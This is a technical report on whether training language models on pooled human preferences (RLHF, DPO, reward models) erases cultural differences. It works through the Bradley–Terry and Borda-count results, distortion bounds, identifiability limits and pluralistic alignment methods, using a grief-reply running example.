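# Does Training on Averaged Preferences Erase Cultural Differences in Language Models? The Argument, the Evidence and the Pluralistic Methods

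## How many people's judgments become one training objective

A large language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on judgments about which answers are better. The standard method combines many people's judgments into a single score that the model learns to maximise. Critics object that a single score favours the values of the majority and removes cultural variety from what models write. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Position* that current methods fit a model to averaged human preferences, and so treat disagreement between people as noise.

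Critics of preference averaging often treat three questions as one. The first is whether models are culturally narrow, which researchers can measure. The second is whether averaging preferences makes them narrow, which is harder to establish because other steps of training could have the same effect. The third is which differences between people a model ought to respect, an ethical and political question that measurement can't settle.

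### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, mostly from the web. A base model does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it produced the right name and then continued with fragments about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. All later training is called post-training, and it is meant to make the model a useful and safe assistant.

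When a user types "I'm struggling with a loss", one good answer includes prayer, the soul of the person who died and the support of a congregation. Another, equally kind, describes grief as a process and mentions friends and a counsellor. The web contains plenty of both, so a base model can produce either. Post-training changes how often each appears.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three steps used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, which set the pattern for later models. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. If the contractor who received the message about a loss wrote a secular reply, secular replies to such messages became more likely. Contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written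 answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give any answer a single score. In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them in place of the contractors, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

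About 40 contractors did this work, and over 96% of the data was in English. Two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time, so a second contractor would often have ranked the answers differently. Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers. To test how well one group's judgments carry over to another, they split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for the groups used in training. The drop is small, but every group came from the same pool of contractors working mainly in English, so the test provides little evidence about how well the models would predict the preferences of readers elsewhere.

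### The formulas

To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lightly adapted:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

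Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, r(x, A) is the score of answer A, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, each answer has a one-half chance of being chosen. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose a message about a loss gets a secular answer and a religious one, and 60 out of 100 annotators prefer the secular answer. The formula then fits best when the secular answer scores about 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 60/40. The gap would be the same whether all 100 annotators were nearly indifferent or 60 were firmly secular and 40 firmly religious, because the scores don't record who preferred what. Across many answers, a reward model trained on such a mixture can rank them roughly by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often each beats the others.

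The next formula describes how the assistant learns from the scores. Developers want high scores, but they do not want the assistant to drift so far from its starting point that it writes nonsense which happens to score well. They therefore choose the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer that the tuned model π writes, and π₀ is the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the tuned model's own answers, with π(y | x) standing for the probability that π gives answer y to prompt x. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The whole second term is the KL penalty. The number λ is the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the cheaper it becomes to move away from the starting model in pursuit of reward. Rafailov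 and colleagues write β for 1/λ, and they give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the assistant among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the assistant from settling on one high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(λ × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The tuned model is the starting model with every answer reweighted by its score. An answer that the starting model almost never gives will stay rare unless it scores very well, so the starting proportions of religious and secular answers matter as much as the annotators' votes. Because λ multiplies the score inside an exponential, a modest difference in score can become a large difference in probability. In the extreme case, the majority's preferred answer gets nearly all the probability, which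 is called preference collapse.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above so that it expresses the score in terms of the two models' probabilities, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels out. What remains is a quantity that developers can minimise directly on the recorded comparisons:

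− average of log σ( (1/λ) × [log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x))] )

Here A is the answer the annotator chose, B is the one she rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Minimising this loss raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and has the most effect on pairs the model still gets wrong. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, but it makes the same assumption about how people choose and pools their choices in the same way.

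### Measuring cultural values

To judge whether a model is culturally narrow, researchers need a record of what people in different places value. Most use the World Values Survey (WVS), which social scientists began in 1981 and repeat every few years. Interviewers ask national samples in dozens of countries largely the same questions, such as how important God is in the respondent's life, whether divorce is ever justifiable, and whether most people can be trusted.

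The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that much of the variation in values between countries falls along two axes. One runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance of minorities, trust in others and political participation. Researchers can plot each country on a map with these two axes, and can add a language model by having it answer the same survey questions.

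An older scheme comes from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared questionnaires filled in by IBM employees around 1970. His dimensions, which later grew to six, include power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism versus collectivism, and uncertainty avoidance. The scores describe national averages and were never meant to describe individuals.

That limit applies to any study that uses countries as units. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, point out that countries contain very different populations, while religious and linguistic communities cross borders. They also use an invented case to show how a national figure can mislead. In a version adapted to the message about a loss, half of a country is devout, and 80% of the devout want the religious answer, compared with 20% of everyone else.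 A model that reverses these two figures still gets the national figure of 50% right, so a country-level comparison finds no error, although the model is wrong by 60 percentage points about each half. Comparing smaller groups would expose the mistake, but they contain fewer respondents, so estimates about them are less certain.

Survey answers are evidence about people's values, but only indirect evidence about which chatbot replies they prefer. A person who tells an interviewer that God is very important in her life may still want practical advice from a chatbot.

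### The argument as a chain

With the pipeline and the yardsticks in place, the case against averaging comes apart into four claims, each of which can fail without the others:

1. People's preferences between answers differ systematically by culture, and not just from one person to the next.
2. Pooling everyone's comparisons into one score hides that difference.
3. Optimising the model against the score enlarges the majority's lead.
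4. Deployed models are narrower as a result.

The claims call for different kinds of evidence. Comparisons from annotators in several countries can help show whether preferences differ by culture. The effects of pooling and optimisation follow largely from the formulas above, but the formulas don't determine how strong those effects are in practice. The final claim needs before-and-after measurements of real models. Its weak point is the phrase "as a result", because a released model may well be narrower than the people it serves for reasons that have little to do with averaging.

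One such reason is uniform example answers. If the answers a model imitates during SFT all share a tone and outlook, the model's own answers can become less varied before anyone compares answers for preference training.

Unrepresentative annotators can also make a model narrow. The early projects had nothing like the fair sample of humanity that the word *averaging* suggests. OpenAI's paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes a voluntary survey, completed by 21 of its labelers, and describes the labelers as "more likely to be White and American". A model that faithfully reflected such a group would be narrow even if its training preserved every disagreement within the group. The remedy would be to recruit other people rather than change the formula.

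The candidate answers can also be alike. Annotators choose only among the answers they are given, and for InstructGPT most of those came from the company's own fine-tuned models. Lambert reports that developers still prefer comparisons between answers from the model in training or closely related models, because these make training more effective. If every candidate reply to the message about a loss is secular, a devout annotator cannot record what she would have wanted.

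Finally, developers make some choices on purpose. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that annotators do the labelling, but the clients and project managers above them often choose which values to prioritise. When a company instructs its annotators to mark down a certain kind of answer, the resulting model follows that policy rather than an average of people's preferences.

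### How much of current training is pooled human preference

The 2022 training recipe is no longer typical, which matters for the whole argument. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of a more recent pipeline. It documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data as well as its models.

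Other models wrote most of Olmo 3's SFT answers. For the version that reasons step by step, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, wrote the replies to everyday chat, the category that includes the message about a loss. The developers chose to exclude one outlook by removing examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". They also removed reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters.

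For DPO on the reasoning model, the team built 200,000 pairs by always labeling an answer from the large model Qwen3 32B as preferred and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as rejected. For the version that answers directly, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs built this way and another 125,000 judged by a GPT model. No person compared answers in either procedure.

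Reinforcement learning came last. About four-fifths of the reasoning model's 105,000 or so prompts were mathematics, programming or precise instructions, where software can check the result. The rest were general chat, and another AI model graded each of those answers between 0 and 1. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from this stage, which they say is now common practice. In the formula, this makes λ infinite, though the algorithm still limits the size of each update and the training stops after a set number of steps. Human taste entered at one point, when the developers chose between finished versions partly by trying them out, which they call a "vibe test".

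Other developers use written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model picks the better of two answers according to a principle from a document that people have written. Newer methods give the AI judge a rubric, which is a checklist for the individual prompt. Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more and one AI judgment less than a cent. But he thinks human data is still in use. NVIDIA's recent models use both human and AI judgments, many companies regard their human data as a competitive advantage, and the proportion of each in the latest leading models is not public.

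"Averaged human preferences" describes InstructGPT much better than Olmo 3. An AI judge may carry over some of the human feedback in its own training, but it applies one set of preferences to every case. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little bias, while AI comparisons are consistent but heavily biased. Training with such a judge could make a model narrow even if no one had combined many people's views.

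### Three forms of pluralism

"Narrow" also needs an opposite. Sorensen and colleagues define three, and the message about a loss can illustrate each.

Overton pluralism means one answer sets out the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. A view counts as reasonable if there is some but not conclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic reply to the grieving user would mention both prayer and counselling. The danger is that a reply creates false balance by giving a fringe position the same standing as a well-supported one.

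Steerable pluralism means that a model can answer faithfully from a given perspective when asked. If the user adds that she is a practising Catholic, the reply draws accurately on Catholic ideas of mourning. A model can fail by producing a stereotype of the group instead of what its members think.

Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers to a prompt, taken together, match the distribution of answers in a population. If 30% of the population would give the religious reply, about 30% of the model's replies should be religious. Someone has to specify the population, and matching it is not always desirable. Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

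A model can satisfy one of these definitions and fail the others. For example, a model that always gives the secular reply unless told otherwise does not reflect the distribution of people's views or present a range of them, but it may still give an excellent Catholic answer to a user who asks for one.

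## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

A reward model's scores do not record who preferred what, so the model has to fit contradictory judgments without information about why they differ. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not available to the reward model. Examples include an annotator's religion, her mood and the labelling instructions she was given.

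They illustrate the problem with a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. If the company trains the chatbot on its users' comparisons, the chatbot will mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information that may determine whether they can afford to study.

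### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that training a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula produces exactly the same ranking as Borda count, which here means ranking each answer by its average chance of beating another one. The proof assumes that every pair of answers comes up equally often, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

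When the scores fit the data best, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so an answer that won more often than another must have the higher score.

Real training meets the assumptions only loosely. Each prompt gets a few comparisons, developers choose which answers to pair, and raising a neural network's score for one answer also shifts its scores for similar answers. The theorem is therefore best read as describing the target of the training objective.

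Borda count can rank answers differently from both majority rule and the average value people place on each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three answers. Answer A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Answer B has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and answer C has a value of 2 for everyone. A has the highest mean value (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and a 60% majority prefers it to each of the others. But B comes first in the Borda count, because 90% of people prefer B to C while only 60% prefer A to C.

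Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by mean value when people's deviations from the mean follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent across answers. These conditions reasonably describe careless clicking, but they fit cultural disagreement badly because some answers divide people far more sharply than others.

### A compromise that loses

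Suppose there are three replies to the message about a loss: a secular one, a religious one, and a balanced one that mentions both prayer and counselling. Everyone likes the balanced reply almost as much as their favourite. Each reply's Borda score below is the sum of its chances of beating each of the other two.

| Reply | Value to 60% of people | Value to 40% of people | Mean value | Borda score, consistent choices | Borda score, noisy choices |
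|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| Balanced | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.19 |
| Religious | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.84 |

If people always choose the reply they value more, the secular reply beats each of the others 60% of the time and scores 1.2. The balanced reply beats the religious one 60% of the time but the secular one only 40% of the time, so it scores 1.0. The balanced reply loses even though its mean value is 1.5 times that of the secular reply. Each comparison records only which reply a person liked better, so a preference of 0.1 counts as much as one of 0.9.

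The result changes if each person chooses with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model. Someone in the larger group now picks the secular reply over the balanced one only 52% of the time, because she hardly cares which she gets. Someone in the smaller group picks the balanced reply over the secular one 71% of the time. Adding up these choices ranks the balanced reply first. The noise helps because people choose against their preference more often when they care less, so how often they pick a reply shows how strongly they prefer it. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that alignment datasets do not record that strength directly.

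Suppose people choose one answer over another with probability σ(*s* × difference in value), where a higher *s* means less noisy choices. The noisy column uses *s* = 1. The compromise stays ahead of the secular reply until *s* reaches about 19.5. At that point annotators are very consistent even about small differences, picking a reply worth just 0.1 more to them seven times out of eight.

The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the pool. If we add a second religious reply, a slightly clumsy one that the 40% value at 0.85 and the 60% at 0, annotators who choose consistently will all prefer the balanced reply to it. The balanced reply's score rises to 2.0 and the secular reply's only to 1.8, so the balanced reply now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three. A developer who generates mostly secular candidates can therefore affect the scores even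 if the annotators are perfectly representative.

Voting theorists have long known that under Borda count, people can benefit from misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive. In the original example with consistent choices, the religious 40% get the secular reply, which is worth nothing to them. If they all pretend to prefer the balanced reply to the religious one, the balanced reply's score rises from 1.0 to 1.4 and it wins.

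"Averaging" is thus an imprecise name for what a reward model does with disagreement. Pooling averages how often people choose each answer. When people choose consistently, this amounts to averaging ranks. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an answer's Borda count then equals its average percentile in each person's own ordering. The pooled ranking approaches a ranking by mean value only as choices become very noisy. Averaging ranks has the advantage of limiting the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

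### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *d*, and the scores follow a bell curve. If an annotator chose answer A over answer B, training minimises

− log Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(d(A)² + d(B)²) )

where Φ turns its argument into the probability that a random score for A exceeds a random score for B. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. An answer that divides annotators should get a wide distribution, and one that everybody finds mediocre should get a narrow one. A summary figure, *r*², gives the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The remainder comes from hidden context, so a low *r*² warns developers that something they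 did not record is affecting the judgments.

To test the method, they used a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on both kinds without indicating which criterion applied to each pair. The prompts revealed the criterion anyway, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. The bell-curve version of the method detected the missing variable, with an *r*² of 0.53 on the mixture, compared with 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone.

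The distributions can also be used to make a reward model favour harmful answers less often. On 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. When the team used the ten-score version and judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Switching to distributions without judging answers this way raised the rate to 32%.

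This experiment used two labelling criteria and no cultural groups, and the method has a limitation that matters more for culture. The formula treats the scores of two answers as independent draws, so the model does not learn that a person who scores the religious reply high will probably score the secular one low. It can flag both replies as divisive without showing that people who like one tend to dislike the other. Judging answers by the bottom of their range would then favour those that offend nobody, which is itself a policy choice.

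### An impossibility theorem

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how badly a single reward model can serve one particular group. They compare the model tuned on everyone's pooled feedback with the best model for that group alone, judging both by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. The difference is the alignment gap. In this report's notation, their theorem states that

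gap ≥ λ² × m × ε × (1 − η) / (64 × L × D²)

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, and ε measures how much its choices differ from those of the other groups. D is the maximum size of an answer's numerical features, m is positive if the answers vary enough to determine the weight of every feature, and L grows as the tuned model's rarest answer becomes rarer. Other things being equal, the guaranteed gap is larger for groups that differ more from the others and contribute less of the data.

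The proof needs strong assumptions. Each group's score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, the data must be unlimited, and one group must be clearly the furthest from the rest. A single set of scores must also reproduce the pooled choice rates exactly, which is often impossible. In the example above, if each person chooses consistently, 60% prefer secular to balanced, 60% balanced to religious, and 60% secular to religious, but scores that fit the first two rates would predict 69% for the third.

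The formula also does not show that the gap grows without limit as optimisation gets stronger, because L grows along with λ² as optimisation pushes some answers towards zero probability. The last step of the published proof also omits a square on ε(1 − η), which is smaller than one, so the argument supports only a smaller bound than the printed one. It still follows that the pooled model is not the best one for a group whose own scores would lead to a different model.

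The conclusion is modest. The theorem applies to any model that treats everyone alike when groups want different things, including the one Chakraborty and colleagues propose, which maximises the reward of the worst-served group. It does not apply to a model that adapts to information about the user. It also does not show that the gap is large or that no good compromise exists. The "minority" in the theorem is the most distinctive group, which need not be small.

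Their experiments help show how quickly a smaller group loses out. GPT-4 simulated two groups of users, one wanting answers a primary school pupil could follow and the other wanting answers only a PhD student could follow. The team trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' preferences and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of users in training | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
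|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy had occurred by the point where one group was twice the size of the other, when predictions for the smaller group were already slightly worse than a coin toss. The users were simulated and deliberately given opposed tastes in difficulty, so the figures are weak evidence of how far real cultural groups would diverge.

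In another experiment, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The model trained on the pooled feedback wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short. The team's alternative method produced reviews that were both positive and short, so in this case a compromise was available that the single reward model did not achieve.

### How much average satisfaction is lost

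Chakraborty and colleagues compare a model with the ideal for one group. A less demanding standard is average satisfaction, but even that can be impossible to guarantee from comparisons. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, answer A is worth 0 to everyone, while answer B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, so B is better on average. If B is instead worth 1 and −3 to the two halves, it is worse on average. If everyone always picks the answer worth more to them, both populations split 50–50 between A and B, and no amount of comparison data will reveal which population the developer is serving.

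Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how costly this ignorance can be. They assume that each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model with sharpness *s*. (They write β for *s*, a letter that Rafailov and colleagues use for the weight of the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is

(highest average value that any permitted model could achieve) / (average value that the method's model achieves)

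in the worst possible population, with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people may get half the satisfaction they could have had. The bounds depend on one quantity:

K(s) = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below K(*s*) when there are many possible answers. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no alternative would beat on average. It achieves exactly K(*s*), with or without a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point.

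RLHF does worse, as does DPO, which is equivalent to it in this analysis. Without a KL limit, their distortion is greater than K(*s*) but at most K(*s*)². For large *s*, it is at least about *s*, twice the Nash figure.

| Sharpness *s* | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning (the best possible) | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
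| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When people choose noisily, even RLHF achieves at least 85% of the possible satisfaction. The guarantees weaken as people become more consistent, for the same reason that the balanced reply lost in the example above. That example is far from the worst case. With perfectly consistent choices, the model ends up with a reply worth 0.6 on average when one worth 0.9 was available, a ratio of 1.5.

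The lower bound comes from a population with two groups. A small minority values one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at a tiny positive amount. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every comparison comes out 50–50. With *s* = 5 and a tiny value of 0.01, the minority makes up about 2.5% of people, and the special answer's average value is 2.5 times that of any other. The data doesn't show this difference, because every answer wins half of its comparisons.

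A KL limit makes the worst case for RLHF and DPO much worse. Their distortion can grow exponentially with *s*, and it is unbounded if certain answers tend to appear together in comparisons. In the exponential case, most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the rare ones between answers the starting model does write, so it can rank these answers in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting model itself, which is closer to common practice.

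A model can have low distortion without being pluralistic. If only the secular and religious replies were available, always giving the secular one would maximise average value. Distortion would then be 1, the best possible score, even though 40% of people got nothing they wanted. Gölz and colleagues call average satisfaction a minimal requirement, and they show that the standard methods cannot guarantee even that.

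### What pooled comparisons cannot reveal

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that when groups conflict, a developer cannot recover their separate preferences from pooled comparisons, however large the dataset. Different combinations of group sizes and group preferences produce exactly the same pooled choices, so more data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the mixture.

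The position paper supports this with a simulation of two groups that have opposite preferences on five attributes. The pooled reward model gave all five a weight close to zero. It predicted the pooled choice rates well, with a mean squared error of 0.008, but its error for each group separately was about eight times as large. A developer who looked only at the overall fit would have seen no problem. The paper therefore proposes that researchers who claim pluralistic results disclose the composition of their groups, the estimates within each group, the size of the identification gap, and how much the results depend on the assumed mixture.

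Even for a single pair of answers, the same split can have very different causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three quantities: the overall lean towards one answer (μ), the amount of lasting disagreement between people (τ), and the share of responses that would be "neither" or "can't say" if the form allowed it (α). Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ. The other two can take any values that satisfy

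α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For the 60–40 split between the secular and religious replies, μ is 0.2. Lasting disagreement could be anywhere from zero, if every annotator had a 60% chance of choosing the secular reply, to 0.96, if 60% of annotators always chose the secular reply and 40% always chose the religious one. Alternatively, up to 80% of the responses could come from people who had no preference and clicked because they had to. A developer should average away random clicking, but might personalise answers for two groups with firm preferences, and could ask a follow-up question where people have no clear preference.

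Asking annotators the same question twice distinguishes random answers from firm disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ equals twice the difference between how often two annotators disagree with each other and how often one annotator disagrees with herself. With a 60–40 split, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 48% of the time, whatever the cause. If every annotator answers at random with those odds, each also contradicts herself 48% of the time, and τ is zero. If every annotator always gives the same answer, nobody contradicts herself, and τ is 2 × 0.48 = 0.96. Likewise, the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's contractors doesn't show whether they had different values or were inconsistent.

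An option to abstain reveals α directly, and developers need both additions to recover all three quantities. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, and they assume that an annotator's second judgment is independent of her first, given her stable preferences. A real annotator may remember her earlier choice and repeat it, which would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

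Repeated comparisons show that people differ persistently, but not who they are or whether culture contributes to the difference. Finding that out requires information about the annotators. Even an anonymous identifier would help, because a developer could see that the people who chose the religious reply to one prompt also made similar choices on others. Gölz and colleagues note in discussing their lower bound that, with two or more comparisons per person, an elaborate method might find the special answer from patterns within each person's choices, but RLHF and Nash learning do not use those patterns. Fitting several reward models to pooled data does not solve the problem either. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes ensembles of reward models that jointly match the pooled choices while preserving disagreement, but many different ensembles can match the same choices,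 so an ensemble's members need not correspond to any real group.

With group labels, a developer can estimate each group's preferences separately and then decide how to combine them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) presents this as the main benefit of keeping each party's feedback apart, because the developer explicitly chooses how to weigh the groups instead of leaving the weights as a side effect of pooling.

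*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that if the groups a user belongs to are known both in training and in use, one method can achieve the K(*s*) distortion guarantee for every group at once, even when groups overlap. The guarantee approaches 1, the best possible value, for a group whose members share a favourite answer, provided the KL limit allows the model to give that answer. Group labels unrelated to preferences bring no improvement.

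They tested the method on one comparison per person, simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served of six groups, Nash learning on the whole population gave a distortion of 1.28, which was worse than the 1.12 from choosing a coffee at random. The group-aware method gave 1.08. The groups reflected traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise, and the researchers selected them partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so the result demonstrates the method but does not estimate how much cultural labels would help.

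### When several answers are acceptable

Forced choices can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people in Malaysia to judge AI answers to locally sensitive questions on subjects such as religion, language and workplace politics. They chose Malaysia because several reasonable perspectives coexist there. The country's independence, for example, can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it to form Malaysia.

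The final sample had 20 participants from Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous backgrounds, and 107 prompts. For each prompt, three participants read three answers from different models and marked each one as acceptable or not, with a short reason. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the approval of a majority of the participants who judged them. A procedure that kept only the most popular answer would have discarded the others. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

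The 79% figure can't show by itself that the answers represented different cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported answers. The figure therefore reflects how readily participants accepted answers. Chua and colleagues anticipate the objection that people accepted answers indiscriminately, and reply that participants who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority. They also cite the participants' written reasons, which are better evidence, but the paper presents only a few as illustrations. The study also can't show which groups accepted which answers, because each prompt had only three judges, assigned without regard to background.

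There is stronger evidence that people often find more than one answer acceptable. In 225 of 321 cases (70%), a participant accepted more than one of the three answers. A forced choice would have recorded only the preferred answer each time, without showing that another was also acceptable.

However, if two answers each win about half of their comparisons, a reward model gives them similar scores, and a language model tuned gently on those scores will keep producing both. The single-winner rule that Chua and colleagues criticise describes the extreme case of preference collapse.

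## How optimisation enlarges a small majority

A short calculation shows how gentle the tuning has to be for both answers to survive. Let J(π) stand for the quantity that tuning maximises, the average score minus the KL penalty. The best possible model, π*, is the reweighted starting model: each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability, π₀(y | x), times exp(λ × r(x, y)), with λ the optimisation pressure. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give a compact proof. Multiplying J by λ and writing the KL penalty as an average of logarithms gives

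λ × J(π) = average of log[π₀(y | x) × exp(λ × r(x, y)) / π(y | x)]

where the average runs over the answers that π writes. The numerator equals Z(x) × π*(y | x), with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities of π* add up to one. So

λ × J(π) = log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)

The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π and π* are identical, so J is highest at π = π*. Tuning therefore moves the model towards a fixed target. The developer has already set the proportions in that target by choosing the scores, the starting model and λ.

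### A 60–40 split under pressure

For two answers A and B, the constant Z(x) cancels and the target becomes a simple ratio:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp(λ × [r(A) − r(B)])

In the running example, 60% of annotators prefer the secular reply, so it scores ln 1.5 higher than the religious one. The exponential then equals 1.5 raised to the power λ. For each of three starting models, the table gives the share of secular replies in the best possible model.

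| λ | Start: 50% secular | Start: 80% secular | Start: 20% secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 97% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 99.6% | 94% |

If the starting model gives both kinds of reply equally often and λ = 1, the trained model reproduces the annotators' split exactly. At λ = 10, religious replies almost disappear, even though the reward model's unchanged scores still imply a 60–40 split. The loss in this example therefore comes from optimisation rather than from the reward model.

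A narrower majority has the same effect but needs a larger λ. If 51% of annotators prefer the secular reply and the model starts out giving each reply half the time, it gives the secular reply 60% of the time at λ = 10 and 98% of the time at λ = 100.

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores, because only their product enters the formula. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. The table uses scores on the scale at which the Bradley–Terry formula reproduces people's choices. Developers who rescale rewards during training therefore change the effective pressure, even if λ stays the same.

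### Matching the annotators' proportions

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this distortion an algorithmic bias because it remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Without a KL penalty, a 51–49 split leads the tuned model to give the majority's answer with 100% probability. With the penalty, the tuned model is guaranteed to reproduce the reward model's proportions only if λ = 1 and the starting model gives every answer the same probability, which no real starting model does. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family does not remove the dependence on the starting model.

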